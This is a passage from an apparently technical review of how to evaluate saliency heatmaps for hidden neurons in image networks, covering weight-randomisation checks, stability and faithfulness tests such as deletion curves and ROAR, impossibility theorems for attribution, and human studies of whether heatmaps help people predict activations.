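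*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) summarises a different objection, raised by Binder and colleagues (2023). Randomising the weights from the top down tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so the most active units still make large contributions. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with activations 10 and 1, and we draw new weights for both from the same bell-shaped distribution around zero. Ignoring signs, the first input still makes the larger contribution 94 percent of the time. The randomised neuron then depends mostly on that input, so a heatmap that still highlights it is right. But the sign of the contribution matches the original only half the time. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern for integrated gradients, so it is hard to call that result a failure.

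The premise is easier to defend if it only requires the heatmap to change when the regions that drive the neuron change, or when their effect changes sign. The z⁺ rule fails even this weaker requirement, since in the two-unit example it gives nearly the same heatmap to neurons that start from different units. Guided backpropagation also fails it in the random networks that Nie and colleagues analysed, where it produces the same picture for every output.

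Zheng and colleagues accept that guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule are insensitive to random weights. They prove that, in a random network with one large hidden layer, a broad family of rules that filter out negative terms approximately reproduces the input. They interpret the heatmap as showing the input information that a network uses, rather than the importance of each pixel. Such a heatmap may be useful for studying a whole network, but a viewer can't rely on it to show which pixels matter to a single neuron, because much of this information passes through units that the whole layer shares.

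Researchers still use the top-down test. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) randomises the final layer and then the last block of a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and compares the heatmaps of 200 X-rays by rank correlation. Most layers therefore keep their trained weights, the situation Binder and colleagues warn about. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a vision transformer's layers in turn and finds more similarity by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation, so the choice of measure matters for transformers too. The amount of change also depends on the attribution method. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) fine-tuned three networks on chest X-rays. Two of the networks swapped places in a ranking of stability when the method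 changed from LayerCAM to Grad-CAM++.

### Two controls for an interval's sample

Two inexpensive controls can reveal whether a method is specific enough for the neuron under study.

**The same images with another neuron.** One check is to compare the neuron's heatmap for each image in the sample with heatmaps for perhaps 20 other neurons in the same layer that are also active on that image. In a convolutional layer, the heatmaps should all be computed for the same position, because otherwise they may differ only in where the activation peaks. Averaging the scores over blocks of about 16 by 16 pixels before calculating a signed correlation keeps pixel-level noise from making similar heatmaps look different. If the correlations are nearly all close to 1, the heatmap reveals little about this neuron in particular.

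High correlations are less worrying when the image has a single object on a plain background, or when the other neurons respond to the same thing. Pairs like those of Yona and Greenfeld avoid this problem. Such a pair puts an image from neuron A's interval next to one that activates neuron B but hardly affects A. Covering each half should confirm that the two neurons depend on different halves. A neuron-specific method should then mark the correct half for nearly every neuron, whereas a method that ignores the choice of neuron marks the same half for both and is right for exactly one of them in each pair.

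One test of whether a heatmap depends on the neuron shuffles the neuron's incoming weights, which changes what it responds to but preserves the weights' histogram. The test uses the pre-activation as the target, because the shuffled neuron may be inactive on many of the images. It computes new heatmaps for the same images, even though most of their activations will have left the interval, and repeats this with several shuffles. It then randomises the layers below one at a time, moving towards the pixels. The results give the correlation between the original and new heatmaps, both with signs and with absolute values.

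If the backward heatmap doesn't change after shuffling, either the method is insensitive to the neuron or the shuffled neuron still depends on the same regions. Occlusion helps distinguish these explanations. If the occlusion heatmap moves after shuffling but the backward heatmap doesn't, the backward method is probably at fault. If neither moves, the image may contain only one region that could affect the neuron, and a more cluttered photograph would be a better test.

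Both controls are worth running separately for each interval, because images from a lower interval may contain different objects and activate different units in earlier layers.

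## Whether the highlighted regions are the ones that matter

A heatmap can depend on the right neuron and still highlight the wrong regions. It is faithful if the regions it marks are the ones that affect the activation. Researchers also test whether heatmaps are stable, meaning that they hardly change when the image changes in a way that doesn't affect the output. A stable heatmap can still be unfaithful, though the two properties are easy to confuse because an unstable heatmap looks untrustworthy. For example, a program that draws the same round spot in the centre of every image produces perfectly stable heatmaps, but they are always wrong for a neuron that responds to sky along the upper edge of photographs.

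Most published tests of either property use class scores. Only some of the results carry over to hidden neurons by a short argument.

### Adding a constant to the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed how images are encoded without changing what the network computes. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and adjusted only the biases in the first layer. If m is what they add to the input, the new bias is b − w·m, and the pre-activation stays the same:

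w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b.

Every later neuron then has the same activation too. The argument therefore covers hidden neurons, although the published heatmaps are for class scores.

For example, a neuron might receive a single pixel with weight 2. The pixel is 0.8 in the first encoding and −0.2 in the second.

| | Pixel 0.8, bias 0 | Pixel −0.2, bias 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1.6 | 1.6 |
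| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1.6 | −0.4 |

Kindermans and colleagues also found that the gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical heatmaps for the two networks, while gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and a form of relevance propagation did not. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged.

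The −0.4 in the last row is correct. Zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, and the neuron's activation is 0.4 lower for this pixel than for a white one. The first heatmap compares the pixel with black and the second compares it with white, so a researcher who doesn't notice the difference could misread them.

A black baseline also failed when m was an image instead of a single number. Kindermans and colleagues drew a cat and calculated an m that made the gradient times input heatmap for one particular digit show the cat. The cat also appeared in the integrated gradients heatmaps, because they had added m to the images but not to the baseline. If m is also added to the baseline, the difference (x + m) − (x′ + m) is still x − x′, and the original heatmap returns. For any neuron, the safe practice is to choose an ordinary image as the baseline and preprocess it the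 same way as the photographs.

### Small changes to the image

Heatmaps can also change when the network stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) that two similar images with the same predicted class can have very different heatmaps. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, cite Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) for a similar finding with image changes too small to see. These results are for class predictions and come from deliberate searches for image changes that disrupt the heatmap, so they don't show how often an ordinary crop or a little noise would alter a neuron's heatmap.

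One reply is that a heatmap should change wherever the network's gradient does. For the "either" neuron, min(1, s1 + s2), the activation is 0.99 and the gradient is 1 for each region when s1 = s2 = 0.495. When s1 = s2 = 0.505, the activation is 1 and the gradient is 0. The gradient heatmap goes from bright to blank, although the image and the activation barely change. Both heatmaps are correct, because tiny changes to the regions stop affecting the activation once s1 + s2 exceeds 1. With baseline strengths of 0, the integrated gradients attribution for each region rises only from 0.495 to 0.5.

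The reply convincingly defends the gradient's accuracy, but it doesn't make the heatmap more useful for learning what the neuron responds to. We learn little about the neuron in general from a description that holds for one photograph but not for a nearly identical one. Ghorbani and colleagues themselves cite the network's fragility as a source of the problem.

### Network, method and measure

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual stability tests measure the network's weaknesses instead of the heatmap method's. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class of about half the copies of an image, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it for 85 percent. Heatmaps can be expected to differ when the outputs do, so they compare an image only with nearby images whose score for the predicted class differs by at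 most δ. A small generator network, trained separately for each image, produces these neighbours, and the stability score is the average distance between their heatmaps and the original image's heatmap.

Kiourti and colleagues tried this on pairs of networks, one well trained and one badly trained. On CIFAR-10, the two had accuracies of 83.9 and 56.9 percent. An earlier stability measure ranked integrated gradients last for the good network and fourth for the bad one, but the new measure ranked all methods in the same order for both. They conclude that the new measure reflects only the method. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the measure doesn't correct for the size of the scores. Halving every score in a heatmap would halve the distance, so the order may stay the same partly because some methods produce smaller scores than others.

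Their idea suits activation intervals well. A researcher can add slight noise to a sampled image, keep only the copies whose activation stays close to the original, and compare their heatmaps. Any differences between the heatmaps are then not due to a change in activation.

Elangovan and Ting use "stability" in a different sense, to mean how little an image's heatmap changes while the network is fine-tuned. Their chest X-ray networks swapped ranks when the attribution method changed, so they conclude that stability is a property of the network and method together. Their main measure is the overlap (IoU) of the highlighted areas before and after fine-tuning, but they also published the correlation between the two heatmaps.

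| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

With either method, ResNet50V2 is the least stable network when stability is measured by overlap and the most stable when it is measured by correlation. The choice of measure therefore matters at least as much as the choice of method, and any claim about stability needs to include the network, the method and the measure. These results are again for class predictions and come from two closely related methods.

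### Deletion and insertion curves

The usual test of faithfulness removes parts of the image in the order given by the heatmap. Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, popularised two versions. Deletion starts with the full image and removes the highest-scoring regions first. If the heatmap is good, the output falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. Insertion starts with an empty image and restores the highest-scoring regions first, so a good heatmap gives a large area. The published curves mostly plot the probability of a class, but one can plot a neuron's activation instead.

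Suppose a photograph with an activation of 8 has four regions of equal size. The dog's face contributes 5 to the activation, the collar 2, the grass 1 and the sky 0, and the contributions add up. The area under the curve is its average height.

| Order of removal | Activation after removing 0 to 4 regions | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Face, collar, grass, sky | 8, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Sky, grass, collar, face | 8, 8, 7, 5, 0 | 6 |
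| Random order, on average | 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 4 |

Dividing by the original activation gives 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5, which makes photographs from different intervals easier to compare. This comparison can be unreliable in a low interval, because the empty image may have nearly the same activation as the photograph, and small side effects of the removal may then determine the curve's shape.

Even when heatmaps rank the regions perfectly, the area under the deletion curve can differ between neurons. Suppose an image consists of the two regions of the toy neurons at full strength and an equally large background, and the heatmap correctly ranks the background last. The deletion curve is 1, 0, 0, 0 for the "both" neuron, with an area of 0.17, and 1, 1, 0, 0 for the "either" neuron, with an area of 0.5. The areas can therefore show which of two heatmaps is better for the same neuron and image, but not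 whether one neuron's heatmaps are more faithful than another's.

Deletion and insertion can also disagree. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) cites an earlier evaluation in which methods that did well on one did badly on the other. This can happen in a simple case, such as a photograph of two dogs and a neuron whose activation is 1 if it receives the eyes and muzzle of the same dog, and 0 otherwise.

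| Order | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Left eyes, left muzzle, right eyes, right muzzle | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 (area 0.63) | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 (area 0.63) |
| Left eyes, right eyes, left muzzle, right muzzle | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 (area 0.38) | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 (area 0.38) |

The first order scores better on insertion because it completes one dog as soon as possible, while the second scores better on deletion because it damages both dogs as soon as possible. Both orders are valid because insertion tests which regions are sufficient and deletion tests which are necessary.

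Both curves use only the order of the scores. A test that Kiourti and colleagues call fidelity also uses their size. It removes many random sets of pixels S and correlates the sum of the scores in each set with the resulting fall in output, f(x) − f(x_S). In their comparison on class scores, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method and had the lowest fidelity.

SmoothGrad is stable and has low fidelity, but this doesn't clearly show that its heatmaps are wrong. Some of the low fidelity probably arises because SmoothGrad averages gradients, and a gradient predicts the effect of removing a pixel only after it is multiplied by the difference between the pixel's value and the baseline. Integrated gradients and gradient times input include such a multiplication, and both had higher fidelity despite being less stable.

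### Unfamiliar images and retraining

Deletion curves have the same weakness as occlusion heatmaps. The output may fall because images with holes differ from the network's training images, rather than because the removed pixels mattered.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68 percent of clean ImageNet images correctly, but only 0.5 percent after they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed for classification was evidently still there, so the first network's drop in accuracy is poor evidence that the missing pixels were important.

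Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), uses this retraining to evaluate heatmaps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, from 10 to 90 percent of each image, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images. Hooker and colleagues did this five times for every method and percentage.
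4. Compare the drop in accuracy with the drop after removing random pixels. A good heatmap should cause a larger one.

The first check of the procedure used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. The inputs were removed in the worst order, with the useless ones first. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until 75 percent of the inputs were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

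On ImageNet and two other image collections, the gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random removal. Plain SmoothGrad did worse than the individual heatmaps it averages. Two SmoothGrad variants did far better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy heatmaps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

These verdicts may depend as much on the shape of the heatmaps as on their content. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) processed finished heatmaps without using the network or the data, so the processing couldn't add any information about the network. The ROAR scores often improved anyway, which the paper traces to a bias toward blurry masks. The 63.53 percent suggests that this bias arises because scattered missing pixels leave enough of the image to show roughly what was there, while a solid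 hole hides it.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70 percent of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth heatmaps, was among the best methods, and another method performed as well once its heatmaps were smoothed.

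Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the heatmaps. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes from this that ROAR indicates which features matter in the dataset more than which ones a particular network uses.

This limitation restricts ROAR to output neurons, because a network trained from scratch has no counterpart of a particular hidden neuron, the same obstacle as in the test with shuffled labels. Training a new network to predict the original neuron's activations from the altered images doesn't solve the problem, because the new network could use features that the neuron ignores. Suppose the neuron responds to snow, and a good heatmap leads a researcher to remove all of it. The new network could still predict high activations from the skis and the ski lift, so the heatmap would score poorly even though the neuron never used either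 of them.

The alternative is to keep the network unchanged and improve the fill. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), several studies after ROAR found problems with using one fixed value to fill the gaps. Rong and colleagues' ROAD (remove and debias, 2022) uses a fill that keeps the altered images closer to the training data. One fill of this kind gives each missing pixel a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise.

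The approach keeps the original network, so it can be applied directly to hidden neurons. But it can restore what it was supposed to remove. For instance, a missing patch of grass surrounded by grass can be filled in with grass again. Song and colleagues found that blurriness is associated with good scores in ROAD too.

### How the design of the test changes the verdict

Poolpol and colleagues compared four ways of removing image content on the same network and heatmaps. They used a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or without a lesion, and calculated deletion curves for the class scores on 116 test samples. Three of the methods replaced the removed content with a fixed intensity. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the chosen patches from the transformer's attention, so no artificial content takes their place.

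The table shows the area under the deletion curve for three of their methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the attention weights of all layers, and HiResCAM multiplies gradients and activations position by position, as LayerCAM does.

| Method | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
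| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

All three methods are clearly better than chance with attention masking, but none is with the black fill, where HiResCAM looks slightly worse than a random order. The black value used was far outside the range of any real scan, so removing almost any patch probably disrupted the network. The order of the top two methods also changed between fills, but their confidence intervals overlap every time, so this is weaker evidence than the contrast with random removal. The network was right on only 57 percent of the test samples, though a heatmap should be faithful to a mediocre network too.

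Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each method's heatmaps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order, while HiResCAM's hardly changed. A heatmap that mixes several targets can therefore lose most of its usefulness for any one of them. This is a reason not to judge a single neuron by a heatmap for its whole layer.

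Attention masking also works for hidden neurons in a transformer. The researcher only has to decide how to treat the masked patches when computing the image-level activation, because a mean that leaves them out is taken over fewer patches.

Turning a heatmap into a mask also requires choosing a cut-off, which can change how methods rank. Aksoy compared seven methods on 500 skin images by how well the highlighted area overlapped with an outline of the lesion. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of an image, ranked fourth with a cut-off of 0.3 and first with a cut-off of 0.7. Its overlap was 0.1565 at both cut-offs, so its rank changed only because the other methods' scores did.

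Aksoy avoids choosing an arbitrary cut-off by adding up the overlap over all cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95, but this doesn't test faithfulness. If a classifier relied on a ruler next to the lesion, a faithful heatmap would highlight the ruler and get the worst score. The same problem arises when a neuron's heatmap is compared with an outline of the object that the researcher expects the neuron to detect.

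### What complete heatmaps can't reveal

The tests so far compare particular methods on particular networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). It is linear if, when the function is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, f(x) = Σ f_j(x_j), pixel j gets the same score it would get from f_j alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

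Suppose a researcher wants to know how f behaves when pixel j varies by up to δ around its current value, say whether f rises or falls. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The pixel can take values on both sides of this small range, and the baseline has some probability of lying outside it. A black baseline meets this condition for a pixel that is well above black.
- The class of functions that f might belong to is rich. Whatever f does inside the small range, the class must contain functions that do the same there and continue outside it in any way that consists of two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

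Now take any rule that decides between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the heatmap alone. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all functions with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. Under the two assumptions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the heatmap can guarantee more.

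A positive integrated gradients score doesn't mean that more of the feature gives more activation. Completeness makes the scores add up to the difference in activation between the image and the baseline, which may be far from the image. Suppose the input is a single pixel with value 0.8 and the baseline is 0. Neuron A's activation rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at 0.8. Neuron B's activation also starts at 0, but it rises to 1.2 at 0.7 and then falls to 1 at 0.8. Integrated gradients gives the pixel a score of 1 for both neurons, but making the pixel slightly brighter raises A's activation and lowers B's.

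The toy neurons are another example. With baseline strengths of 0, integrated gradients gives them identical heatmaps at s1 = s2 = 1, even though weakening one region lowers only the "both" neuron's activation.

The theorem is about functions in general, so it applies to a hidden neuron if the neuron could compute a rich enough set of functions. That is plausible for a neuron many layers deep, but false for a first-layer neuron, which can only apply ReLU to a weighted sum.

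### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns what a user can infer from attribution scores, and it is limited in several ways. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which isn't quite right, because integrated gradients satisfies both properties.

The theorem is a worst-case guarantee, and training doesn't produce arbitrary functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of several datasets and used heatmaps to predict how changing a single feature would affect the class outputs. On the three image datasets, they changed one pixel at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance, consistent with the theorem, but so were the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. The effect of one pixel may be very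 hard to predict, and the experiment doesn't show whether heatmaps do better for whole regions such as a dog's face.

The theorem also doesn't cover every question. For extremely small changes, the gradient is reliable by definition, as Bilodeau and colleagues also prove. A much larger change, such as replacing a region with the baseline, can take the pixels outside the small range that the theorem assumes. Even then, a complete method can give the wrong answer. Each region of the "either" neuron has a score of 0.5, but covering only one of them changes nothing.

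Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, recommend giving up completeness, along with the rule that irrelevant features must score zero. They prove that any method with these two properties and linearity must equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus an error term that shrinks as the function becomes less curved. However, the bound on the error grows with the number of pixels, and ReLU networks have sharp bends, so the result may have little bearing on real heatmaps.

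*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a separate theorem that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The theorem requires several models that fit the data about equally well, whereas a neuron's heatmap explains one fixed network.

The most useful way forward is to test a specific question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that enough evaluations of the function can answer the questions that defeat complete heatmaps, provided the function can't change too abruptly. Suppose f changes by at most L per unit of input, and the question is whether it ever exceeds ε while one feature varies by up to δ around a point where f is 0. If the researcher tries n random values, the chance of detecting such a change is at least

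1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations give 92 percent. The number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for ten pixels.

Such a test should therefore remove whole features rather than individual pixels. If heatmaps mark the snow in ten photographs from an interval, the researcher can cover the snow and check whether the activation stays in the interval. Covering the snow and three unmarked areas of similar size, one at a time and with three different fills each, takes 120 forward passes for the ten photographs. If only covering the snow moves the activation out of the interval, and it does so with every fill, this is evidence about the hidden neuron that doesn't rely on any result for class scores.

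## What people can infer from the heatmaps

Covering the snow in ten photographs can confirm that the heatmaps mark a region the neuron depends on, but not that a person will learn from them what the neuron responds to. Faithfulness concerns only the heatmap and the neuron, while usefulness also depends on the viewer. A faithful heatmap for a gravel neuron may cover an entire photograph of a road without helping the viewer work out that the neuron responds to gravel. An unfaithful heatmap, such as a sharp outline of a dog from guided backpropagation, may convince the viewer that a neuron detects dogs when it doesn't.

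Researchers can measure how useful an explanation is by asking people to predict something they haven't seen, such as which of two images activates a neuron more. Most such experiments used either example images to explain neurons or heatmaps to explain class decisions.

### Predicting activations from top images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people can predict the activations of channels in InceptionV1. In the main version, each participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine from the opposite extreme. These were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images optimised for the channel. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that activated the channel more strongly.

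Ten participants chose correctly 92 percent of the time with photographs as references and 82 percent with synthetic images. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A second experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between experts and lay people. With only one strongly activating reference, accuracy was 73 percent for a photograph and 65 percent for a synthetic image, so a single top image is much less informative than a full set.

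Guessing alone gives 50 percent accuracy, so these percentages overstate how often participants know the answer. If participants either know the answer or guess, 92 percent accuracy means they know it 84 percent of the time, and 73 percent means they know it 46 percent of the time. Borowski and colleagues also chose the most extreme photographs to find out how well people could do at best.

### Predicting the effect of covering a region

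Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a harder task that comes closer to testing heatmaps for neurons in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activated an InceptionV1 channel and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a 90 by 90 pixel square, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. The two places are the highest and lowest points of an occlusion heatmap, so participants effectively had to guess where the heatmap would be brightest.

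The online experiment had five groups of 50 people. Accuracy was 60 percent without references and 66 to 68 percent with any kind of reference. Choosing the copy that left the main object more visible would have given 63 percent. The references therefore added little to what people could guess from the photograph itself.

One group saw reference photographs in which everything was blurred except the patch that mattered most to the channel. These photographs, essentially heatmaps reduced to a single spot, helped no more than ordinary ones did. The margins of error were 3 to 5 percentage points, so a small benefit is possible. Blurring also removes context that a transparent heatmap would leave visible. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that people will understand a neuron once they know where to look.

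### Why accuracy falls at less extreme activations

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task of Borowski and colleagues with 767 neurons from nine networks, including vision transformers. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80 percent for every network, and the newer networks were no easier to understand than InceptionV1. The local contrast of a neuron's activation maps was only weakly correlated with how easy people found the neuron (rank correlations from −0.24 to 0.14), so strong contrast is not a reliable sign that people will understand it.

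For ResNet-50 and a CLIP version of it, they then used less extreme photographs in the question. The more strongly activating one now came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activations, while the references remained at the extremes. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the lower percentiles. With synthetic references, it was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. The neurons that people predicted best at the extremes weren't necessarily the ones they predicted best at lower activations.

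Even the 99th percentile can lie in the middle of the activation range. In the exponential example, it is an activation of 4.6, in the middle of the five equal-width intervals. The 95th and 85th percentiles, at 3.0 and 1.9, fall in the two intervals below.

One possible cause of the drop is that less extreme images show different content, such as the dog-like animals that activate channel 136 of ResNet-50 less strongly than snow does. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel consider this unlikely because the activations of 15 InceptionV1 neurons formed a single peak that tapered off smoothly. But two kinds of content can also produce such a histogram. If the activations for snow and for dog-like animals follow exponential distributions with different means, their combined histogram falls smoothly, without a second peak.

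The other cause is that the two photographs become more similar in activation. In the exponential example, the 99th and 1st percentiles are 4.6 and 0.01, while the 85th and 15th are 1.9 and 0.16. Even someone who fully understood the neuron might find the second pair harder. The covering experiment supports this explanation, since accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies.

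A description based on the top images may not apply to a sample from a middle interval. The experiment doesn't show that middle intervals are incomprehensible, because no participant saw reference images from them. Showing people reference images from the same interval as the photographs in the question would directly test whether they can understand it.

### Heatmaps for class decisions

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested heatmaps with 1,150 online participants, who had to learn to predict a classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answer and a heatmap. They then predicted its answers for seven new images, shown without heatmaps because these could have given the answer away. One comparison group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps that marked visually striking regions and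 did not depend on the classifier.

The table gives each group's accuracy relative to the group without heatmaps, so 1.34 means 34 percent higher. Asterisks mark the statistically significant improvements.

| Heatmap during training | Husky or wolf | Two plant families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
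| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Striking regions | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its answers correctly 82 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who saw none. No method helped participants predict the answers for the two foxes.

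Differences in faithfulness didn't explain these results, because in the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among the best on a deletion test. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where to look but not what matters there. Snow and a husky occupy different parts of the picture, so a heatmap can show which one the classifier uses. But if a heatmap marks a fox's ear, the viewer doesn't know whether the ear's shape, size or colour matters.

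They found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This fits their explanation, but the comparison covers only three tasks. They had also chosen the foxes because the classifier often confused them, and half of the examples were errors, so there may have been no simple rule for participants to learn.

People may also accept a wrong prediction shown with a heatmap. In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues showed people a bird photograph, the classifier's prediction and a Grad-CAM heatmap. Participants accepted 72.4 percent of the correct predictions and 67.2 percent of the wrong ones. For ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 percent. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but they had no comparison group without heatmaps, so it is unclear how much the heatmaps increased people's confidence.

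In another task, participants saw four heatmaps of the same bird photograph, each for a different unnamed class, and had to choose the correct class. They succeeded 71.2 percent of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4 percent when it was wrong. Guessing would give 25 percent. When asked instead which class the classifier had chosen, they were right 69.2 percent of the time when the classifier was right and 53.6 percent when it was wrong. They could often identify the classifier's wrong choice without realising that it was wrong. This is compatible with the heatmaps being faithful, because a faithful heatmap explains a decision whether or not the decision is correct.

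*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when the concepts are vague. The criticism concerns explanations based on example patches, but it is also a good reason to test neuron heatmaps by asking people for predictions instead of ratings.

### Recent work on single features

The experiments on heatmaps concern class decisions, where viewers have a set of possible answers, whereas viewers of a hidden neuron's heatmap have to come up with the description themselves. Recent work on sparse autoencoder features addresses parts of this problem. In 2025, Han and colleagues drew heatmaps for single features and tested them with insertion curves rather than human participants. Inserting the regions they found by tracing a feature back to the input restored its activation better than inserting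 the patches where the feature was most active.

In 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues used a language model in place of the person. For five top-activating images, it received captions of image patches and the feature's activation on each patch, and named what they had in common. A language model then used this name to predict the patch activations on five other top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. They ran a user study to validate the score, but it evaluates descriptions, not heatmaps. Whether heatmaps help people predict the activations of a single neuron or feature still seems to be unknown.

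The chosen images also leave out most of the activation range. In the exponential example, there is a 95 percent chance that none of five random images falls in the middle interval, between 4.4 and 6.6. A description could therefore score well even if it were wrong about that interval.

### Naming the object under the hot spot

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel point out that the top images for a neuron that responds to feathers would probably show birds, so a viewer can't easily tell feathers from beaks, claws or blue sky. With a good heatmap, the viewer can rule out the sky. But if the heatmap marks a wing, the viewer may name the neuron "wing" or "bird", although the same pixels also contain a texture, a colour and an outline.

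People tend to rely on what stands out. In the covering experiment, their choices agreed most with a rule that kept visible the region people were likely to look at. A heatmap may strengthen this tendency by drawing attention to one object, though none of these experiments measured that.

People make a related error when they overlook the context a feature depends on. Han and colleagues describe a "roaring face" feature that requires eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. Someone who names only the most noticeable part would call it a mouth feature.

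If the brightest part of every heatmap in a sample is a wasp on a flower, at least three descriptions of what the neuron responds to fit the heatmaps. People can tell these descriptions apart by testing the neuron on altered images.

| Possible cause | Wasp in greyscale | Yellow and black warning tape | Wasp on a plain background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a wasp | High | Low | High |
| Yellow and black stripes | Low | High | High |
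| Wasp together with a flower | High | Low | Low |

The entries are the activations each description predicts. More photographs of wasps on flowers wouldn't help distinguish the three descriptions, because all three predict a high activation for such photographs.

### A blind test

A blind test can show whether a description works on images that played no part in writing it. For a neuron like the one in the exponential example, it could work as follows:

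1. Set the limits at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which gives four intervals with at least 100 images each. Remove near-duplicates and draw 20 images at random from each interval.
2. Use ten images from each interval for naming and keep the other ten for testing.
3. Show the first person the naming images with their heatmaps, grouped by interval. This person describes what the neuron responds to in each interval.
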